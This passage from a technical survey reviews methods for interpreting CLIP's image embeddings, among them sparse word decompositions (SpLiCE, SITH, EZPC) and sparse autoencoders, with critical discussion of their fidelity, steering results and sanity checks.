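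For a typical image, the list has 5 to 20 words. The top seven concepts for one MSCOCO photograph include the text on a sign in the scene, which is consistent with the typographic attacks. Another image's list includes "blackandwhite bw", so the embedding carries information about a picture's style as well as its content.

### What the words leave out

A sum of words can describe an embedding only if CLIP combines concepts roughly by addition. To test this, the team pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank canvas and found the weighted sum of their embeddings that best matched the combined image's embedding. On ImageNet, the best weights had means of 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding, so addition is a usable but rough approximation.

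Replacing each image embedding in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 with a sum of 20 to 35 words lowered zero-shot accuracy from 90% to 86% on the object dataset Caltech101, from 67% to 66% on the scene dataset SUN397, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. But by cosine similarity, the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from 15,000 random directions.

Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly "noise", such as lighting or camera position, which words should not capture. But the result would be the same if the vocabulary could not express some meaningful content. Many ImageNet classes are animals with names like "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, so part of what was missing did matter. With 512 words per image, SpLiCE recovers all of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, but this is weak support for their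 view because the embeddings have only 512 dimensions, and 512 words can reproduce almost any such vector.

SpLiCE did much worse in a later comparison. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ran it with default settings on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP. It scored 38.9% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 69.3% for CLIP itself, and 7.0% on 200 bird species, compared with 47.4%. The bird score is probably so low largely because the species are hard to tell apart in one or two words. The choice of model does not obviously explain the difference from the earlier results, since Bhalla and colleagues had found a similar trade-off for this ResNet and the vision transformer. Users of SpLiCE should therefore measure how much accuracy it loses on their own model and task before trusting its word lists.

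Larger models may be harder to describe this way. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that reconstructions using the same number of concepts are less accurate for ViT-L/14, which has 768-dimensional embeddings, than for ViT-B/32.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that exact reconstruction is the wrong goal. Centring gives the image and text embeddings the same mean, but their distributions still have different shapes. They also object that SpLiCE fits each image separately, so it may describe similar images in different words. Their method, GRACE, trains one decomposition for all images to preserve the similarities between them. It also learns a rotation that moves the word embeddings closer to the image embeddings. The drawback is that the link between a word and its direction then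 depends partly on GRACE's training, not only on CLIP.

SpLiCE gives each word a weight, so an analyst can delete a word by setting its weight to zero and then rebuild the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from the embeddings of celebrity photographs. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The deletion is well targeted, but it is made after CLIP has computed the embedding, so it doesn't show which part of the network detected the glasses.

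### What a head reads and writes

Gentile and colleagues' method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), instead analyses each attention head's value-output matrix $W_{VO}$, which determines what the head takes from a patch and passes on. Unlike the attention weights, this matrix is the same for every image.

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple steps. For a patch vector $x$, the head's output before attention weighting is

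$$
xW_{VO}=\sum_{j=1}^{64}\sigma_j\,(x\cdot u_j)\,v_j
$$

Each $u_j$ is a reading direction, each $v_j$ is a writing direction, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ scales what the head reads along $u_j$ and writes along $v_j$. Suppose a patch has a component of 2 along $u_j$, $\sigma_j$ is 1.5, and the attention weight from the class token to the patch is 0.1. The head then adds $0.1\times1.5\times2\,v_j = 0.3\,v_j$ to the class token.

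A head in ViT-L/14 has at most 64 such pairs. The team studied the last four layers of the OpenCLIP version, which are the layers Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled. Each layer has 16 heads, so there are $4\times16\times64=4{,}096$ writing directions.

To describe a writing direction in words, SITH applies the final layer normalisation and the projection into the joint space, then centres the result as SpLiCE does. Centring is easier to justify for SpLiCE because it starts from complete image embeddings, which share an offset. A singular vector is only a direction in which a head can push an embedding, so it may not have that offset.

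### Choosing words that belong together

SITH builds its word list one word at a time. A standard algorithm, non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, would always pick the word that best matches the part of the vector still unexplained. The lists it produces are accurate but often jumbled. Gentile and colleagues' version, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), adds a bonus for words that resemble those already on the list:

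$$
\text{score}(i)=\langle r,\gamma_i\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\langle\gamma_i,\gamma_j\rangle
$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the embedding of candidate word $i$, $r$ is the unexplained remainder, and $S$ is the set of words chosen so far. The first term measures how much a word helps the reconstruction, and the second measures its coherence with the words in $S$. Only the first term applies to the first word, because $S$ is still empty. After each choice, COMP refits all the weights, keeping them nonnegative, and computes a new remainder.

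Suppose "red" is already on the list. "Telephone" has a match of 0.25 with the remainder and a resemblance of 0.2 to "red", while "scarlet" has a match of 0.15 and a resemblance of 0.7. At $\lambda=0.3$, "telephone" scores $0.25+0.06=0.31$ and "scarlet" scores $0.15+0.21=0.36$, so COMP chooses "scarlet" where the standard algorithm would choose "telephone".

These are the strongest words for four writing directions:

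| Layer and head | Words and weights |
|---|---|
| 23, 8 | "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15) |
| 22, 7 | "late december" (0.19), "winterwear" (0.18), "barren trees in winter" (0.17) |
| 21, 11 | "ocean beach" (0.13), "surf culture" (0.12), "sandiego" (0.11) |
| 20, 4 | "two girls" (0.21), "doublepack" (0.21), "two combatants" (0.19) |

TextSpan had also linked head 11 of layer 21 with locations and head 7 of layer 22 with seasons. SITH found similar themes from the weights, so they are unlikely to be caused by the particular ImageNet photographs that TextSpan used. SITH also gives more detail, such as which direction within a colour head represents red. Gentile and colleagues found colour heads in ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 too.

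They scored lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 words per vector for fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a vector and its reconstruction. For interpretability, the language model GPT-5-mini rated how clearly the words share a theme, from 1 to 5. Taking the most similar words gave coherent lists but poor fidelity, and adding more words hardly improved it. The standard algorithm had high fidelity and low coherence, and COMP fell between the two, with a better balance. Both scores were highest in the last layer and declined in earlier ones, perhaps because the final projection suits those layers less well. Even 50 words did not reconstruct every vector.

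The interpretability score should be read with caution because COMP selects for the same property that GPT-5-mini rates. A direction that really combined "red" and "telephone" would get a word list that made it look more coherent than it is. Checking fidelity guards against this, as does a test in which the team replaced the last layer's writing directions with their reconstructions and found almost no loss of zero-shot accuracy on several datasets.

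Another difficulty is that reversing the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so neither choice of sign is the "true" one. Gentile and colleagues ignore the sign when they compare vectors between models, but COMP uses only positive weights and therefore describes only one choice of sign. In the colour head, one pair reads "yellow" and writes "blue". The same pair also responds to the opposite of yellow by writing the opposite of blue, but the labels don't describe what those opposites look like.

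### Turning directions up and down

If the labels are right, changing a singular value should change how much the model uses the labelled property. On Waterbirds, GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each word list concerned a background or location, and the team set the singular values of all vectors rated 3 or more out of 5 to zero. Zero-shot accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Edit | Overall | Worst group |
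|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random singular values set to zero | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads chosen with TextSpan set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions chosen with SITH set to zero | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Random edits made results slightly worse, so the labels clearly helped to choose the right directions. The gain over removing whole heads is only 2.6 points in the worst group, which suggests that most of the background information was in heads that carried mainly that kind of information. Waterbirds also favours any method that suppresses backgrounds, as TextSpan's results on real animal photographs showed.

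The other edits had small effects. To make searches return safe content, the team zeroed directions with clearly unsafe labels and set the singular values of moderately unsafe ones to −1, which reverses their output. For unsafe image queries, the right safe caption appeared in the top ten results 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 62.3%. For unsafe text queries, the edit made almost no difference (29.3% to 29.5%). Strengthening directions whose labels resembled a task's class names raised accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft.

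Gentile and colleagues also compared heads before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. They fine-tuned the value and output matrices of the last four layers on flowers, pets or birds. The writing directions stayed very similar, and they concluded that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing directions instead of learning new ones.

Decomposing the difference between the old and new matrices gave directions whose labels were mostly related to the task, such as "alpine flowers" or "english bulldog". This test is lenient, since one word about nature in general was enough for a direction to count as related to the flower task. The similarity measure also gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a new but weak direction would barely affect it. The conclusion is plausible for short fine-tuning of these matrices, where ten passes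 through a small dataset give little opportunity for other changes, but it may not hold for longer training.

### How far "data-free" goes

SITH finds its directions from the weights alone, so unlike TextSpan it doesn't depend on a choice of probing images. Labeling the directions also requires CLIP's text encoder, a concept pool and an average image embedding. The team computed that average from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, so the labels depend on those images, but only through their average.

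The choice of concept pool matters most. SITH uses ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge with 1.35 million entries. SpLiCE's vocabulary would not have worked for the safety edits because its makers had removed unsafe terms. Its pruning of near-duplicates can also merge "cherry red" with "scarlet red". Of the four pools the team tried, ConceptNet gave the most accurate reconstructions. But ConceptNet is 90 times the size of SpLiCE's vocabulary, so it also offers more close matches by chance, including odd ones. For example, the words for a reading direction that the team summarises as "orange" include "cyanodiethylgold".

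An analyst also can't tell from the weights which directions a head uses on real images. A head writes along $v_j$ only if it attends to patches with a component along $u_j$. A direction with a large singular value may be inactive for nearly all photographs, while one with a small singular value may matter regularly because images align strongly with it. SITH describes only what a head can write, so an analyst has to run images through the model to learn what it does write.

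### Labelling an encoder with its partner

SpLiCE and SITH both use CLIP's text encoder to explain its image encoder. Text embeddings are the right units for explaining how CLIP classifies an image, because CLIP does this by comparing the image with text embeddings. For other purposes, one could object that the explanation is circular, because the two encoders were trained together.

The labels can mislead a person who reads them as ordinary English, because a word's embedding reflects what CLIP learned about the word, which can differ from what the reader takes it to mean. In ViT-H/14, one direction that the researchers summarise as "green, purple" has "lakers and celtics" as its strongest label. The label fits because of the two teams' colours, and the direction probably has nothing to do with basketball.

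It can also be impossible to tell which encoder an association comes from. SpLiCE lists "doll" among the top concepts for ImageNet's kimono class, although all the pictures show real people. The image encoder may represent people in kimonos as doll-like, or the text encoder may place "doll" near Japanese dress because of the captions in its training data. The decomposition looks the same in both cases. Zero-shot accuracy cannot distinguish them either, because it is measured by comparing an embedding rebuilt from text embeddings with other text embeddings from the same encoder.

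Evidence from outside the text encoder answers part of the objection. Using only the image encoder, Gentile and colleagues ranked CC12M images by how closely the class token matched each singular vector. GPT-5-mini then judged whether the top images fitted the words COMP had chosen, and agreement was high in all four layers. SpLiCE found "lilac flowers" in ImageNet's monarch butterfly class, and when Bhalla and colleagues checked the photographs, nearly half showed purple flowers. For photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, SpLiCE's weights for "yellow" and "convertible" generally followed the true shares of yellow cars and convertibles each year.

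So the labels often describe something that is in the pictures, but these checks only test words the method has already produced. If the image encoder represents a property that the text encoder cannot express, the property ends up in the unexplained remainder, where it looks like noise. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary of words with dictionaries learned from activations, which can at least give such a property its own direction.

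### What changes when a prompt is learned

Sparse combinations of words can also describe text embeddings. Prompt learning keeps CLIP's weights frozen but replaces the words "A photo of a" with vectors trained to improve classification. The learned prompt works better but doesn't correspond to a readable sentence. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) decomposed class prompts this way before and after training, using OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, 11 datasets and a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

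On average, 1.6 of a prompt's ten strongest words were still in the top ten after training, and 6.8 had dropped below rank 100. The change was greatest for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which training raised accuracy by 60.3 percentage points. For its class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" were replaced by "defend" and "baseman". Across the 11 datasets, larger changes in the words correlated with larger gains in accuracy ($r=0.64$), but this is weak evidence because there are so few datasets and one is an extreme case.

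Kamiya and colleagues needed about 450 words to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned prompts, so the top ten words are a small part of the description and not enough to conclude that the learned prompt is about baseball. Related words can also replace one another in the solution, as "sled dog" replaced "dog" and "snow" in the example above, so some of the turnover may come from this instability rather than from training.

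Kamiya and colleagues give a geometric reason why the weights of unexpected words might rise. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so moving a prompt's embedding further in the direction it already points barely changes its score. Adding a direction at right angles to the prompt changes the score more if that direction also aligns with the images. The calculation assumes that training adjusts the word weights directly, which it doesn't, so it makes the pattern less surprising but doesn't explain why particular words rise.

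The study has no intervention test, as Kamiya and colleagues point out. One could remove "defend" and "baseman" from the rebuilt prompt and check whether it classifies cropland less well. Without such a test, the lists show that the embedding moved far from the class's ordinary vocabulary, but not that the new words caused the better accuracy.

### A trained layer of concepts

Ozdemir and colleagues' own method, EZPC, explains why CLIP chose a class by dividing the score among concepts such as "a short beak". It uses a matrix $A$ with one column $A_j$ per concept and computes

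$$
\text{score}(x,k)=\sum_{j}(v_x\cdot A_j)(t_k\cdot A_j)
$$

where $v_x$ is the image embedding and $t_k$ the embedding of class name $k$. A concept contributes strongly if both the image and the class name align with it. Training starts with the concepts' text embeddings as columns and pursues two goals: keeping the columns close to those embeddings, and making the scores reproduce CLIP's probabilities. CLIP itself stays frozen.

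Unlike SpLiCE, EZPC does not solve a new optimisation problem for each image. It took 5.9 milliseconds per image, about as long as CLIP alone, while SpLiCE took 339. Its accuracy is also close to CLIP's. Each accuracy below is the harmonic mean, in percent, of the accuracy on classes included in EZPC's training and the accuracy on classes left out of it.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Images given the same class by both |
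|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 69.3 | 68.2 | 92.9 |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4 | 46.5 | 84.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0 | 48.1 | 72.4 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2 | 35.2 | 79.9 |

The last column matters more for an explanation, because when EZPC and CLIP classify an image differently, EZPC explains a decision that CLIP did not make. This happens for more than a quarter of the images on the full ImageNet.

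To test faithfulness, Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the ten largest concept contributions from the score of the predicted class. The prediction changed for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% when they subtracted ten random contributions. They take this as evidence that CLIP relies on the concepts, but the score is by definition the sum of the contributions, so removing the largest ones has to lower it most. The test therefore confirms how EZPC computes its scores but doesn't show whether CLIP relies on the concepts.

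The columns also probably no longer represent the concepts they are named after. With the original text embeddings as columns, accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes was close to chance, so training had to change them substantially. The trained columns have an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with their starting points, which is lower than the average of 0.69 between two different concepts in the original set. Ozdemir and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 0.65 as a sign that the columns kept their meaning.

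Some columns clearly keep their meaning. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, the patch that responded most to "a blue-gray body" lay on the bird 96.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". Others are questionable. The concepts for the cardinal include "a red head" but also "a pack of dholes", a kind of wild dog. Checking whether each trained column is closer to its own phrase than to the other 4,750 would show how common such cases are.

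## Sparse autoencoders on the image encoder

SpLiCE and SITH describe CLIP's image encoder with a fixed list of words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions from the encoder's activations, without using words. The analyst then works out what each direction represents.

### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as phones and rulers, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A layer with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more concepts if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the concepts occur together. Each concept is then spread over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent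 several concepts.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, with "parrot" in the direction (1, 0), "ruler" in (0.6, 0.8) and "phone" in (−0.6, 0.8). The second neuron has the value 0.8 for both rulers and phones, so the images that activate it most include both. The three directions describe this layer better than its two neurons do, and an SAE is meant to find such directions.

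### How an SAE works

An SAE compresses an activation vector $x$ into a few active features and then rebuilds it:

$$
z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_j z_j d_j
$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and the sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero. The resulting score for feature $j$ is its activation, $z_j$. The decoder sums the feature directions $d_j$, each weighted by its activation, and adds a learned offset $b$. An SAE often has many times more features than $x$ has dimensions.

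In the simplest version, $\sigma$ sets only negative scores to zero, and the loss penalises activity:

$$
\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1
$$

An SAE minimises the same two terms as SpLiCE, reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, but it also adjusts the directions. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ highest scores.

For example, a top-k SAE with $k=1$ and no offset could use the three directions above in both its encoder and its decoder. An image of a ruler gives $x=(1.2,\,1.6)$. The scores are 1.2 for "parrot", 2.0 for "ruler" and 0.56 for "phone". The SAE keeps "ruler" and rebuilds $x$ exactly, as $2.0\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.2,\,1.6)$.

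An image with a parrot and a phone, each at strength 1, gives $x=(0.4,\,0.8)$. The scores are 0.4, 0.88 and 0.4, so the SAE again keeps "ruler". The image contains no ruler, yet the SAE's output still captures 96.8% of the vector's squared length. An SAE can therefore reconstruct an activation well from the wrong features, even when its dictionary is right.

CLIP stays frozen throughout. The SAE is a separate network that starts from random weights and learns from stored CLIP activations, usually from ImageNet images, without labels or captions. An analyst can read the SAE's features while CLIP runs normally, or feed the SAE's reconstruction of the activation back into CLIP, which creates a modified model.

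### Measuring how focused a feature is

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the class token at several layers of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and scored how monosemantic each feature is. They used DINOv2, a separate image network, to measure how similar any two images are, and rescaled the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the feature's rescaled activations on the two images.

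Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 on three images. The first two images have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The pairs get weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.09, so the score is $(0.72+0.01+0.009)/1.09\approx0.68$. The two pairs that include the third image get little weight because the feature responds weakly to it.

To check the score against human judgement, the team showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority of the three answers per pair agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they were far apart.

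The best of the original neurons scored 0.01. With the same number of units, the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and type of SAE. With 64 times as many units, they reached 1.00. The average feature scored much lower, at most 0.23 in SAEs that kept about 20 features active, and only 0.03 to 0.06 in layer 11. Allowing only one active feature raised the average to 0.37, but the SAE then explained only 31.3% of the variance in the activations. With 50 active features, it explained 74.9%, but the average score fell to 0.07.

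The comparison with neurons is less clear than these numbers suggest. An ordinary neuron is at least slightly active for nearly every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of all images, even if the images that activate it most are alike. This would explain why the neurons' scores barely differ. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model instead of DINOv2, neurons averaged 0.48, about the same as the 0.47 that Liang and colleagues found for arbitrary pairs of CLIP image embeddings. A near-perfect score can also mean little, since a feature that responds only to two near-identical photographs will score close to 1.

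### Steering through features

An analyst can also set a feature to a chosen value and observe how the output changes. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 49,152 features on every layer of a ViT-B/32. They set one feature at a time to a high value in all patches and recorded how this changed CLIP's probabilities over a 5,000-word vocabulary.

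The steerability measure squares the change in each word's probability and sums the results. A feature scores about 1 if steering it moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if steering spreads the probability evenly over ten words. With a threshold of 0.1, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features in layer 11 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these were almost perfectly steerable, including one that moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features met the threshold.

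A similar share of the original neurons were steerable. The SAE's advantage is that it has 64 times as many units. In samples of a quarter of layer 11's units, steering SAE features could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering the original neurons could reach about 50.

The measure doesn't account for meaning, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would still count as highly steerable. It also uses an activation of 150, chosen because higher values had no further effect. At that extreme, a feature may behave differently than it does for an ordinary photograph. A feature may also fail the test because it works only together with others, or because the vocabulary lacks the right word for it.

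Switching features off is closer to normal operation. Joseph and colleagues selected features that were more active when a spurious cue was present and set them to zero. When the task was to classify gender in celebrity photographs and the cue was blond hair, accuracy in the worst group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing neurons chosen in the same way raised it to 78.9% at best. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they accepted losses of up to four points in other groups. They report the best SAE for each layer and task, which favours the SAEs somewhat.

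The method worked better against typographic attacks. Removing 495 features from the last layer, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 54% to 79% on another set of attacks. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token for the text prompt, reached 73% and 83% on the two attack sets, and combining the two methods gave 73% and 88%.

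Adjusting SAE features can also change what a multimodal language model writes. LLaVA receives images through CLIP's image encoder, so Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP and the language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil feature, the poem first mentioned attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Setting a "knife" feature to negative values removed the knives from a description of a cutting board but left the strawberries. At intermediate values, LLaVA called the knives wooden utensils.

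In a larger test, LLaVA described an image in one word while the team set one feature to 100. The similarity between that word and the feature's top images rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between them. The team did not compare this with steering the activations in random directions, so the result shows that the features influence the text but not how much better they work than random directions.

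### What adaptation changes

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, used an SAE to study how CLIP improves at a new task. Their PatchSAE takes as input the class token and all 196 patch tokens from the eleventh of a ViT-B/16's twelve layers, so it shows where in an image each feature is active. One feature responds to the printed word "MILK".

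They first checked that the features matter for classification. Switching off the features most often active for an image's true class sharply lowered ImageNet accuracy, while switching off the same number of random features made little difference until the number was large. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top features of the true class, but it is less convincing because choosing features by the true class partly reveals the answer.

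The team then compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, a prompt-learning method that adds trained vectors to the inputs of both encoders. The table shows accuracy on the classes included in that training and the average number of top features per class that were unchanged or new.

| Dataset | Accuracy, % | Top features kept | New top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.6 → 97.5 | 11.25 | 0.00 |
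| Flowers102 | 56.3 → 88.1 | 10.81 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1 → 75.2 | 8.85 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6 → 73.1 | 6.90 | 4.10 |

For flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points with practically the same features. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly links existing features to the right classes, with EuroSAT as the main exception. Accuracy on flower classes left out of training fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.4%, which supports the view that MaPLe learned links for particular classes rather than learning to recognize flowers better in general.

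However, the SAE was trained on the original CLIP, so it would have no feature for a new direction created by adaptation. Such a direction would end up in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues repeated the tests with SAEs trained on the adapted model and found that the original SAE transferred well, so a large new component is unlikely. MaPLe also changes the class prompts, so some of the new links may lie in the text encoder, where Kamiya and colleagues found large changes after prompt learning.

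### Which features an answer depends on

Knowing that a feature responds to cranes doesn't show how much it contributed to a particular match. A quick way to estimate this, known as the logit lens, is to compare the feature's direction with the caption's embedding. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead estimate how much the similarity $y$ would fall if the feature's activation $a_j$ were zero:

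$$
R_j\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\;\propto\;a_j\big(\hat v_j\cdot\hat t-y\,\hat v_j\cdot\hat x\big)
$$

Here $\hat v_j$, $\hat t$ and $\hat x$ are the directions of the feature, the caption and the whole image in the joint space. The right-hand side leaves out a positive scale factor and assumes the shift in the last layer normalisation is small. The subtracted term is needed because a feature that points the same way as the whole embedding mainly lengthens it, which doesn't change the cosine.

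Suppose $y=0.25$. A feature with a cosine of 0.30 to the caption and 0.2 to the image gets $0.30-0.05=0.25$. A feature with cosines of 0.20 and 0.9 gets $0.20-0.225=-0.025$. Under the logit lens, both would count as support for the caption, but removing the second would slightly raise the similarity. When the team deleted features in order of importance, CLIP's scores fell faster with this method's ranking than with rankings from the logit lens and the other methods they tried.

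They applied it to SAEs with 30,000 features on the final class token of four CLIP models. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each feature usually contributes. They then looked for images outside the class that CLIP matched strongly with the class name because some feature contributed far more than usual. After checking the flagged features by hand, they had over 220 failures of four kinds:

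- words with several meanings, such as "crane"
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- text printed in the image
- spurious visual cues.

The team found that CLIP's text prompts were more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings, but much worse at handling ambiguous names and printed text. Adding a template such as "an image of" helped more with printed text than with ambiguous names.

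Most features in these SAEs are hard to interpret. In ViT-L/14, 17,455 features were active on at least 20 images, and for the majority, the images that activated them most had little in common. Features with stronger activations tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.75). An analyst who examines the most influential features therefore sees ones that are easier to interpret than most of the dictionary.

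### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's explanation omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for all twelve layers (0 to 11) of a ViT-B/32, with measurements for each. The table covers SAEs trained on the class token alone. "Loss recovered" is 100% if inserting the SAE leaves CLIP's classification loss unchanged, and 0% if it raises the loss as much as setting the layer's output to zero.

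| Layer | Activity penalty: variance explained | Active features | Loss recovered | Top-64: variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 507 | 100.0% | 93% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 76% | 623 | 99.8% | 87% | 100.1% |
| 11 | 65% | 386 | 84.2% | 84% | 103.0% |

In the last layer, the top-64 SAE fails to reconstruct 16% of the variance, yet inserting it lowers CLIP's loss. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE may remove noise. But the loss they use is a poor measure of accuracy. Intact CLIP has a loss of 6.762, while guessing among 1,000 classes gives $\ln 1000\approx6.908$. CLIP classifies far better than this small difference implies, so the calculation probably left out the factor of 100 by which CLIP multiplies its cosines. Accuracy is a more useful measure, and inserting an SAE into Lim and colleagues' ViT-B/16 lowered it from 68.3% to 64.8%.

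High explained variance can also be misleading. An SAE trained on all tokens explained 98.4% of the variance in the last layer, but it used an average of 1,405 active features to describe vectors of only 768 numbers. SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 typically use 12 to 74. The difference may arise because images contain more information per patch than text does per word, or because SAE training methods developed for language suit images poorly. When Joseph and colleagues limited CLIP's SAEs to 64 or 128 active features, they still found polysemantic features.

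### Missing, unstable and silent features

An SAE can learn a feature only for something that varies in its training images. Lim and colleagues trained an SAE on ImageNet and found that a feature usually picked out the same concept in other datasets that contained it. Where a dataset lacked the concept, the feature was weakly active or its top images showed no clear concept. An analyst who saw only those images could wrongly conclude that the feature has no meaning. For specialised subjects, researchers have so far trained new SAEs, as Dreyer and colleagues did on photographs of skin lesions.

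Retraining an SAE can also produce a different dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that minor changes to the dataset can significantly change an SAE's dictionary in large vision models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that language-model SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. None of the four CLIP studies compares seeds in its main experiments, so it is unclear how many of their features would reappear after retraining.

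A feature may also fail to activate when it should, a problem that Chanin and colleagues described in language models and named feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for birds and another for parrots. The sparsity penalty is higher when both activate on a picture of a parrot than when only one does, so training may build the general bird direction into the parrot feature. The bird feature then activates on every bird except parrots. Its top images would all show birds, so they would not reveal that it misses parrots.

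Matryoshka SAEs, one of the two types Pach and colleagues tested, should make absorption less likely. They arrange features in nested groups, and the first group has to reconstruct the activation without the more specific features in later groups. On photographs of plants and animals, later groups tended to represent narrower branches of the tree of life, though not at every step. Pach and colleagues did not measure absorption.

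### Random dictionaries that score almost as well

If an SAE finds the concepts that a network uses, it should clearly beat an SAE that cannot learn them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by comparing normally trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first kept its random decoder directions, the second kept its random encoder, and the third could adjust its decoder directions only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting directions.

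The table gives results for one layer of Gemma. In the probing test, a single feature has to predict a property of a text, such as its topic, and guessing scores 0.50. In the editing test, changing features should alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
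| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The features of the SAE with a nearly random decoder also seemed almost as easy to interpret as those of the fully trained SAE. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used that description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE.

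The phrase "nearly random" overstates the restriction. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that component to about 0.31. The probing score was then 0.64 and the editing score 0.68, so the problem remains. Fully trained dictionaries did explain significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they scored significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons for probing and editing. These tests therefore detect some learning, but a good score does not guarantee that a dictionary is correct.

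In another experiment, the team created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. It was the only one that succeeded when all features were equally frequent, recovering 99.9%. On real language models, however, it had no such advantage over the random baselines.

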